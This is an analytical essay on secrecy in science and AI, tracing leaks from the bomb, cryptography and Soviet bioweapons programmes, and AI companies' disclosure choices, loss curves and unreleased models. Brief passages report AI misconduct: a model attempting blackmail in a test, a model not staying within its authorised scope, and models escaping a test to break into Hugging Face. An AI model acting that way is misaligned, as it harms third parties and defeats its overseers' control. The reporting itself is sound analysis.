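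Ord estimates that important ideas leaked within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough, and he expects AI secrets to leak about as fast even under security like that at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs*, an essay calling for much tighter security at AI companies, also uses the fission story, quoting an account of a 1939 meeting at which Bohr opposed secrecy. The story gives more reason to worry about spies than to trust tighter security, because tight wartime security failed against the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union had advantages that may not recur, since it was an American ally during the war and its spies could recruit communist sympathisers.

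Some leaks came from official publications. In August 1945 the US government published a report on the bomb project so that scientists would know what they could discuss and what they had to keep secret. The first version mistakenly included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and stall the reactor. Officials removed it from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and realised that the missing sentence mattered. That autumn, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania worked out more for themselves, starting from the report. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* reports that they wrote a book on the subject because they opposed scientific secrecy.

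### The wrong beliefs on each side

In February 1942 the German army concluded that uranium research would not decide the war soon and handed the work to a civilian ministry. Seven months later the United States gave its own project top priority, partly out of fear that Germany was ahead. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay drawing lessons for AI, describes the American project as a sprint based on a mistake. Ord is puzzled that Britain and America spied so little on the programme they feared. The United States made a major effort to spy on it only after the Normandy landings of 1944.

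Better information might not have stopped the project, since the United States carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945, but it would have let leaders and scientists decide sooner whether to continue. The mistaken belief also persisted. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes Heisenberg as on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, but his programme had not yet produced a working reactor.

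After the war American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union:

| Date of estimate | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Steury observes that estimates of when it would do so had become more precise and less accurate. Analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed little high-grade uranium ore on Soviet territory. They also based their timeline on the American project, although the Soviet Union had spies, German specialists and the knowledge that a bomb was possible.

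Better evidence came from a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported shipments of 30 tons a month of extremely pure calcium, which the Soviet programme used to extract uranium metal. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Shipping papers and aerial photographs supported the source's report. The quantity of calcium implied far more uranium than the surveys allowed, but the analysts trusted the surveys.

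The Soviet Union's first nuclear test, in 1949, stayed secret for less than four weeks. In a collection of declassified documents, Burr (2009) describes how an American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on 3 September and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days before the announcement, one group of analysts repeated its estimate that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. Soviet leaders had hoped that secrecy would keep the United States from speeding up its own programme. After the announcement, Soviet officials tried to suggest that they had had the bomb since 1947. A rival may therefore hide progress at one time and exaggerate it at another for similar reasons. Training an AI model produces no fallout, so outsiders have no equally clear sign that a laboratory has succeeded.

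### Codes invented twice

Traditionally, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes a key that anyone can use to encode a message but keeps the decoding key private. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented the idea, and academics who knew nothing of its work soon reinvented it.

James Ellis of GCHQ showed in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had joined the agency that autumn, found a practical method based on how hard it is to recover two large prime numbers from their product. A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, then found a way for two people to create a shared key over an open line.

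| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| A code based on prime numbers | Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Creating a shared key | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Nearly 3 years |

Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had also reached the basic idea by another route in 1974. GCHQ revealed its work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. For more than two decades it had hidden that it was first, but its lead over the public lasted only three to six years. The agency did little with that lead because the calculations were demanding for the computers of the time. The academics wrongly believed they were first, although Diffie heard a rumour and visited Ellis in 1982, according to Steven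 Levy's book *Crypto* (2001). Ellis would say little except that the academics had done more with the idea.

IBM kept another secret about codes for longer. In 1974, its researchers were designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES), and they knew of an attack that feeds a cipher pairs of messages with a chosen difference and studies how the difference spreads. Some patterns appear more often than they would by chance, and these reveal information about the key. The researchers designed the cipher's substitution tables to resist this attack. Don Coppersmith, one of the team, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength Against Attacks* (1994) that IBM consulted the US National Security Agency (NSA) and kept its reasoning quiet. Explaining the tables would have revealed the attack and reduced the American advantage over other countries.

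Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack, which they called differential cryptanalysis, in 1990. For about fifteen years, outsiders had been able to study the finished tables without knowing why IBM had chosen them. The tables were unusually strong, and Biham and Shamir found that changing them often made the cipher easier to break, but many outsiders had suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. Outsiders who study an open-weight model without knowing its training method are in a similar position.

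Secret work wasn't ahead in every area. In 1993 the Japanese researcher Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis. DES had no special protection against it, which suggests that the designers of DES hadn't known about the attack.

### Failed attempts to restrain academics

The US government had much less power over university cryptographers. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the professional body for electrical engineers that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting could break arms-export law. Hellman presented his group's work anyway. On the advice of Stanford's lawyer, he spoke in place of two of his students, for whom a court case would have been harder. The next year the government placed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application for a cipher device, then withdrew it after protests. Justice Department lawyers advised that using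 export rules to control academic publication would violate the Constitution.

The NSA later asked researchers to submit papers for voluntary review. Breit's committee had no more legal power in 1940, but physicists then feared a German bomb and expected credit after the war. Academic cryptographers in peacetime saw no comparable danger, and many thought the public needed strong codes. In 1989 the NSA objected to the release of a paper on ciphers that Merkle had written at Xerox. Someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. The success of an appeal for silence about AI would probably also depend on whether researchers believed in the danger and whether every group agreed to keep quiet.

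### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed and soon expanded its programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be a civilian producer of drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its deputy chief, who wrote *Biohazard* (1999), estimated that the whole programme employed around 60,000 people at its peak.

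An accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons program in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, seized hospital records. Reports reached the West within months, and in 1980 the US government demanded an explanation. Outside experts disagreed for years about the cause. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the US government, at first found the meat story plausible.

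Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes. Their evidence, published with colleagues in 1993, showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) mapped the victims' locations and showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Until this evidence appeared, the known facts had fitted two explanations well enough for people to keep believing the one they preferred.

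Western governments suspected a weapons programme but didn't know its scale until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. British and American teams visited four sites in 1991, where their hosts still denied making weapons. In 1992, Alibek left for the United States and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

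The secret had held for 14 years after the treaty took effect, apart from the suspicion over Sverdlovsk. At the lowest of Grimes's leak rates, the chance of exposure in that time would be about 95% if all 60,000 workers had known the secret, and about 24% if only 5,000 had. Many workers saw only a small part of the programme or believed a cover story about vaccines and defence, so the number who knew was probably closer to 5,000.

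The Soviets also misjudged their rival. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek wrote that he believed it had a hidden programme until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. Fear of such a programme helped to justify breaking the treaty, much as fear of Germany had driven the American bomb project. In the models of AI companies that agree to slow down, a company benefits from cheating when rivals take long enough to notice. The Soviet Union cheated for more than a decade before a defector confirmed it.

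### Would AI secrets last as long?

Governments employed most of the people who kept these secrets and could punish those who talked. Cocks and Ellis risked prosecution if they claimed credit for their work, and Soviet biologists risked much worse. AI companies can sue researchers who break confidentiality agreements, but researchers can resign, and rivals will pay for their skills. A state-run AI project would have more control over its researchers, but it might not stop determined spies.

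Compartmentation worked best in the Soviet biological programme, where staff could do useful work without knowing its purpose. Elsewhere it harmed the programmes that used it. The German army circulated uranium reports only to those it thought needed them, and according to Park and colleagues, Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found boron in his graphite. In Washington, the head of the uranium committee filed away the British study that showed a bomb was practical, and did not show it to his scientists. An AI company could also slow its research by hiding experimental results from most of its researchers. Secrecy does less harm when few colleagues need the information, such as the size of a planned training run.

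None of these groups needed to advertise its secret work to customers. GCHQ had no public-key product to sell, and Biopreparat could make ordinary medicines without mentioning weapons. IBM did sell a cipher, which outsiders could study. Most leading AI companies sell access to their models, so hiding what the models can do costs them revenue. That loss would matter less to a company that earned enough by using its best model internally.

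The number of independent groups matters most for secrets that others can discover for themselves. In these cases, independent discovery took from about two months for the plutonium route to about fifteen years for differential cryptanalysis. Researchers at different AI companies share so much training and reading that another company seems more likely to rediscover a useful training method within months or a few years than to take fifteen years.

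Outsiders cannot uncover a secret activity through their own research, as they might a secret idea. An American biologist could not have learned what Biopreparat was doing by studying anthrax, and a rival cannot discover by experiment that a particular company has a powerful unreleased model. Outsiders learn of such work only if someone reveals it or it leaves a trace they recognise.

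## What AI companies publish, and the reasons they give

Most of what outsiders know about AI companies comes from the companies' own papers, model documentation and blog posts. Until about 2019, the leading laboratories usually described their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. By 2023, several of them published test scores for their best models but little about how they built them. The reasons they gave often depended on what they thought their rivals knew or could do.

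### Withholding weights, then methods

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would make it publish less. This happened in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI described the model's design and size (1.5 billion weights) but released only a version less than a tenth as large, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news and spam.

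When OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full model, it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce it. It argued that holding the model back would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the risks. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and two graduate students at Brown University had posted their own model of the same size, which took about $50,000 of cloud computing to produce. Withholding the weights therefore delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months.

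In November 2019, OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI's caution was unnecessary, because it released each larger version of the model after watching what people did with the smaller ones.

MIRI adopted a stricter policy in November 2018, when its director, Nate Soares, announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to publish them. MIRI wanted to understand how to build AI that people can reliably direct, and Soares worried that the same understanding could help others build powerful AI sooner. Since MIRI had no product to protect, this is one of the clearest cases of withholding for safety. In December 2020, MIRI reported that the research had fallen short of its hopes. Until then, outsiders couldn't tell whether MIRI was hiding important insights or had few to hide, which is the problem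 in Dye's model of managers who may have nothing to report.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, since many companies wanted to build the same thing, and that safety would matter more later. His ranking is more credible than the reverse would have been, because a company gains little by admitting that it is protecting its business.

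OpenAI had described GPT-2's method but withheld its weights, which fits a worry about what users might do. It sold access to GPT-4 but withheld the method, which would be valuable to another developer but of little use to a spammer. Withholding methods may also improve safety by slowing down developers who would be less careful. Anthropic made this argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023, explaining that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company believes this argument or only wants to protect its sales, because it would withhold much the same information in either case.

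### Google, Meta and the rivals who read their papers

Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, in 2017. In May 2023 the Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that February to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. According to the newspaper, Dean said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. This is unusually direct evidence that Google changed its publication policy because of what it believed about a rival.

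Google published the size and training compute of its PaLM model in 2022, but withheld the size of PaLM 2 in May 2023, two months after the GPT-4 report. Once the leading developer hides such facts, others can do so more easily because it no longer suggests weakness.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required authors to convince several colleagues before publishing. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), an essay by the directors of Stanford University's AI institute, gives competitive advantage as the motive. The directors were arguing for more support for university research, so they had a reason to emphasise that companies were publishing less. But former DeepMind researchers gave the newspaper a similar explanation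 and said the company had also become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals'.

The length of the embargo also suggests a commercial motive. After six months, a better way of training models is no less dangerous, but it is less valuable to competitors because some will have found it themselves. Such an embargo would barely change a count of papers over several years, since the delayed papers still appear.

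Meta supported openness for longer. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that releasing any one model's weights gave away little in such a competitive field, and that Meta didn't depend on selling access to models. He also doubted that secrecy would keep models from foreign governments, because those governments were good at espionage and most technology companies were poor at stopping it. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, citing new safety concerns raised by superintelligence.

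Meta had become more secretive before he gave that reason. It released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 but published no technical report. Safety is a poor explanation, because the weights are much more useful to someone planning harm than a description of the training would have been. Meta may have wanted to protect its methods, or it may have seen little to gain from describing a model that disappointed many users.

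Companies have also started to hide part of what their models write. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem in text before answering, but users see only a summary of that text. OpenAI said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". Its staff wanted to read the model's reasoning for signs of deception, so they didn't want to train the model to make that reasoning suitable for customers. OpenAI also had a competitive reason, since rivals could train their own models on the full text. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that showed all its reasoning, and OpenAI responded within weeks by showing more detailed summaries, though it still hid the full text.

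### What the Transparency Index counts

Falling average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index point to the same trend across the industry. The index covers 15 areas, including how companies acquired their data, who can use the model and how they monitor it after release. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that in the December 2025 edition, Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral, a French company, from 55 to 18. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

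Among the six companies scored in every edition of the index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to sixth in 2025, OpenAI fell from second to fifth, and AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

The companies' incentives differ, though. IBM and AI21 Labs weren't competing to build the most capable model in 2025, so they had less to lose by describing their methods. OpenAI and Meta were competing to do so, and OpenAI had more to protect in 2025 than in 2023. The scores are therefore also what one would expect if companies disclose less when they think rivals could use the information.

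The index is a poor guide to hidden capability because it scores documents about a released model. A company could score 100 while keeping a far better model to itself. The index also doesn't distinguish information a company is hiding from information nobody has collected. For example, companies disclose very little about how their models affect society, but they may not know much about that.

Ten of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, disclosed none of the key information on energy, carbon emissions or water. Anyone who knew how much electricity a training run used could estimate its compute, so a company that wants to keep its training compute secret has a reason to withhold its electricity use too.

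Public documents also leave out what companies tell selected people. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents to track 13 organisations and found that developers increasingly share information privately. The public now knows more about how people use AI models, but still doesn't know how often serious incidents occur. A company's score based on public documents could fall even as it tells governments more.

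### Safety research that stays in house

If companies withheld information only for safety, they would have little reason to hide research that makes AI safer. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classifies 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, 383 of those from the companies. It splits credit for joint papers among the institutions involved. By that count, OpenAI published 64 papers on generative AI of any kind, including safety, and Anthropic published 62.

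Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial reasons not to study or publicise harms from their own products. Only 4% of the companies' papers covered high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use, but the figure for universities was only 6%. University researchers have no product to protect, so much of the shortage probably comes from a lack of data or interest. A count of published papers also can't show how much research the companies did but didn't publish.

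Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that much of the company's safety work was unpublished and that it should release more. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser who left in 2024, said constraints on publishing were one of his reasons for leaving. Neither described a plan to hide safety findings. Writing up research takes time that staff could spend on the next model, and many internal results are too small to make a paper.

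Publishing bad news can also hurt a company's reputation. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test, and many news stories treated this as a fault specific to Claude. Anthropic then ran similar tests on other companies' models and found that they often attempted blackmail too. If the public trusts silent AI companies as much as receivers trusted silent senders in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, a company that publishes its models' faults will look worse than rivals with the same faults.

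Some safety research also improves products. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. A company could withhold such work because it sincerely worries that publishing it would speed up AI progress, or it could withhold the work for profit and give the same reason.

### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

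Although OpenAI had withheld technical details of GPT-4, in November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of its models' progress going back to GPT-3.5, including a value for an unreleased model, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely guarded trade secrets. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. He conceded that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

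The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If a text has N tokens and the model gives the i-th correct token a probability of p_i, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N) / N.

A token the model gave a 90% chance adds 0.11 to the sum, one it gave 50% adds 0.69, and one it gave 10% adds 2.30. Lower values therefore mean better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to this average. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

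OpenAI tested its models on part of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The middle columns below convert its figures, assuming natural logarithms as above.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
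| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model that OpenAI tried on open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Even small differences multiply over a passage. A model at 0.76 would give a typical 100-token passage of this code about 10 billion times the probability that a model at 0.99 would.

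In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's released models. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI doing some of the research. Cotra and Denain dated the models by their release, so some of the apparent acceleration could come from OpenAI releasing models sooner after training them.

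The newsletter thezvi points out that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A rival who had seen the curve in late 2025 might have concluded that OpenAI had stalled in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI published the curve only after it had turned sharply downwards. That timing fits Pachocki's stated reason, because faster progress worries him. It also fits what disclosure models predict for a company that has good news and wants others to know it.

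OpenAI still disclosed nothing about the models' size, their data or how it had improved them. A rival could learn how quickly OpenAI's pretraining was progressing and that mathematical breakthroughs had arrived at about 0.76 on this scale, but not how to reach that value. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

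Two companies can get different log-perplexities from equally good models because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total log-loss of 200 on the same 1,000-byte file. If one model's tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 200 longer tokens, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens would give both models the same score, 0.20.

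OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and thezvi worries that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, and the new tokens are longer, the curve understates progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A company whose training data contains more code like OpenAI's would score better on a test that uses OpenAI's code, even if its model were no better overall. Most rivals can't run the test anyway, because the code is private.

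Pachocki also warned that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so log-perplexity can't reach 0. If the minimum is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If the minimum is 0.30, the same fall removes only about 17%. Outsiders who know the score therefore can't tell how much improvement is left.

### How rivals answered

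Within a day, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, replied that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores could be compared directly because Microsoft used the same token system and, with OpenAI's permission, the same test set. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that other companies might need different test material and a score per byte. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS, a payments and technology news site.

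Anthropic published nothing at first, then released its own curve on 4 December. It had sold shares to the public on 19 November, and thezvi suggested that securities law might keep it quiet until 14 December. If the company published a new figure, people could ask why it wasn't in the prospectus, the document that described the business and its risks to investors. That explanation was sensible, but Anthropic published ten days before the suggested date, so either the law was less of an obstacle than it looked from outside or the company had needed the time for something else.

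In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that he was "responding in kind" to OpenAI. Claude's loss curve ran from the first Claude model of 2023 to three models that Anthropic had not released. But Anthropic measured it on its own data and in its own units. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan cautioned that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Outsiders can therefore rank OpenAI against Microsoft on this measure, but not against Anthropic.

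Kaplan mainly objected that a limit based on loss misses reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, created by the research group Epoch AI.

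| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could game such a limit or rely more on reinforcement learning to get around it. He preferred a combination of measures, including tests of finished models and outside auditors working inside the companies.

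The same figures show that a rival can learn little about capability from a loss curve. Someone who knew only the loss of GPT-4o and o1 would have thought them equally good. Anthropic revealed more by publishing capability scores for its unreleased models, one of which scored well above the best Claude model on sale. This ended part of the disclosure lag for those models, while the release lag continued.

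Anthropic also gave a rough upper limit for training compute. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that people often overestimate how much compute its models need. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many far fewer, but he gave no exact figure for any of them. The statement could encourage a rival with few chips, who would learn that a leading model takes less compute to train than expected. It could also worry a rival with many chips, since it suggests that Anthropic's methods are better than outsiders had assumed.

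Three companies published similar kinds of data within two weeks, after years of rarely doing so. This resembles the unravelling in disclosure models, where each disclosure makes the companies that stay silent look worse. According to thezvi, some commentators used OpenAI's release to press Anthropic for its figures, arguing that such numbers couldn't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish them. But a company can satisfy such pressure with figures that outsiders can't compare or check.

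### Disclosures that outsiders can't check

Amodei had discussed this problem two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which he called for a slowdown. He linked to a risk report that Anthropic had published with some passages removed. Such reports run to hundreds of pages, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a remark that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Like Fudenberg and Koh, Amodei proposed letting independent evaluators work inside the companies, although the public might learn little of what they found.

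Amodei developed the proposal at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) explains that he wanted a law requiring companies to assess risks before each new training run and to report serious incidents publicly. Evaluators would have the same access as employees. At the same time, Anthropic was moving the training of sensitive models to isolated computers to make the weights harder to steal. These policies are consistent because a company can tell outsiders more about what its models do while guarding the models more closely.

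The second essay also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the training start. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint can depend on whether rivals can observe it, so an announcement they can't verify may not persuade them to slow down too.

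Anthropic's October prospectus offered some supporting evidence, since it had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that something had probably been delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Rivals may therefore learn more about a company's progress from its financial filings than from its essays, at least about the facts that investors need.

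### Telling the reasons apart

Companies can withhold the same fact to protect profits, to prevent harm or to keep it from spies, and they often have more than one of these reasons. But the reasons lead to different behaviour in other respects:

| | Commercial advantage | Safety | Security against foreign states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research with no use in building better models | Published if it flatters the company | Published | Published unless it exposes weak defences |
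| Dangerous knowledge that rivals already have | Published if it wins credit | Withheld if it would still help people cause harm | Published if foreign states also have it |
| Recipients of private disclosures | Customers and partners | Other developers and safety evaluators | People and agencies that the government trusts |
| When secrecy ends | When the advantage has gone | When safeguards are ready | When foreign states have the information |

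By these tests, safety seems to be the main reason for the secrecy about GPT-2 and for MIRI's policy, while DeepMind's embargo seems mostly commercial. OpenAI had both reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, and Sutskever put competition first. There is less evidence that companies withhold papers mainly for security. They fear the theft of model weights, but they mostly respond by protecting their computers, and Zuckerberg used foreign espionage as an argument for openness.

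Copyright lawsuits are a fourth explanation for secrecy about training data. Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 against AI developers by 2025. A company facing such a suit has a reason to hide what it trained on even if the information would be useless to rivals, criminals and spies.

Internal records would be the best evidence of why companies withhold research. An evaluator inside a company could read the papers it chose not to publish, note the reasons staff gave at the time, and check a year later whether rivals had found the same results. If most of the withheld papers contained nothing dangerous but would have helped a competitor, the safety reasons the company gives publicly would deserve little weight.

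Outsiders can use the loss curves as a weaker test of the companies' reasons for publishing. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs while progress was fast. If safety was the main reason, they should keep publishing when progress slows or a rival's curve looks better, so stopping then would suggest that commercial advantage was probably more important.

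## Models that companies keep in house

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures for models that nobody outside the companies could use, so customers and foreign rivals are judging them partly by older work. The known dates for a dozen models indicate roughly how much older that work is.

### A dozen models and their dates

According to OpenAI's safety documentation, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. The news site Semafor reported on 1 February 2023 that Microsoft would soon put GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. The first users got the new Bing a week later. Some of them used GPT-4 for five weeks without knowing it, because Microsoft didn't confirm until the model's official launch on 14 March that Bing had been running it.

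Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, describes a screenshot of a usage page for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In the week ending 1 November 2026, one account had sent 19.8% of its requests to "gpt-6.2-astra", although the menu offered only GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian business magazine article.

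Anthropic said in June 2024 that it would release Claude 3.5 Opus later that year, but it never did. In November, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had trained the model but found the improvement too small to justify its size and cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed in December that the model was good, and that Anthropic preferred to use it to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no larger model had played any part in training Sonnet. Outsiders still can't tell how good Claude 3.5 Opus was or whether Anthropic made use of it.

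Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from late February 2026. Fortune revealed the model in late March, after Anthropic left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April. The company considered its hacking abilities too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 50 partners, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*

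The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed the postponement on 18 November.

Two other unreleased models became known through mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from the same model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported.

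In mid-November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had built the proof with a research version of Claude. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, said they had formally verified it. If so, an error in the reasoning is very unlikely. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, so the proof is also less likely to establish something subtly different. But other outlets report only that Alpöge presented a proof, and wider acceptance will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication and a two-year wait before it awards its million-dollar prize for a solution.

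The remaining cases come from an accident and an audit. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) notes that one of them was unreleased and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved. In November METR published a study of Anthropic that gave codenames to four unreleased models, which The Indian Express lists in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had already disclosed one of them, Model 2, in August, describing it as somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 and for internal use only, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

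| Model | Existed by | Outsiders first learned | How they learned | Released | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 1 February 2023 | Press report | 14 March 2023 | OpenAI, Semafor |
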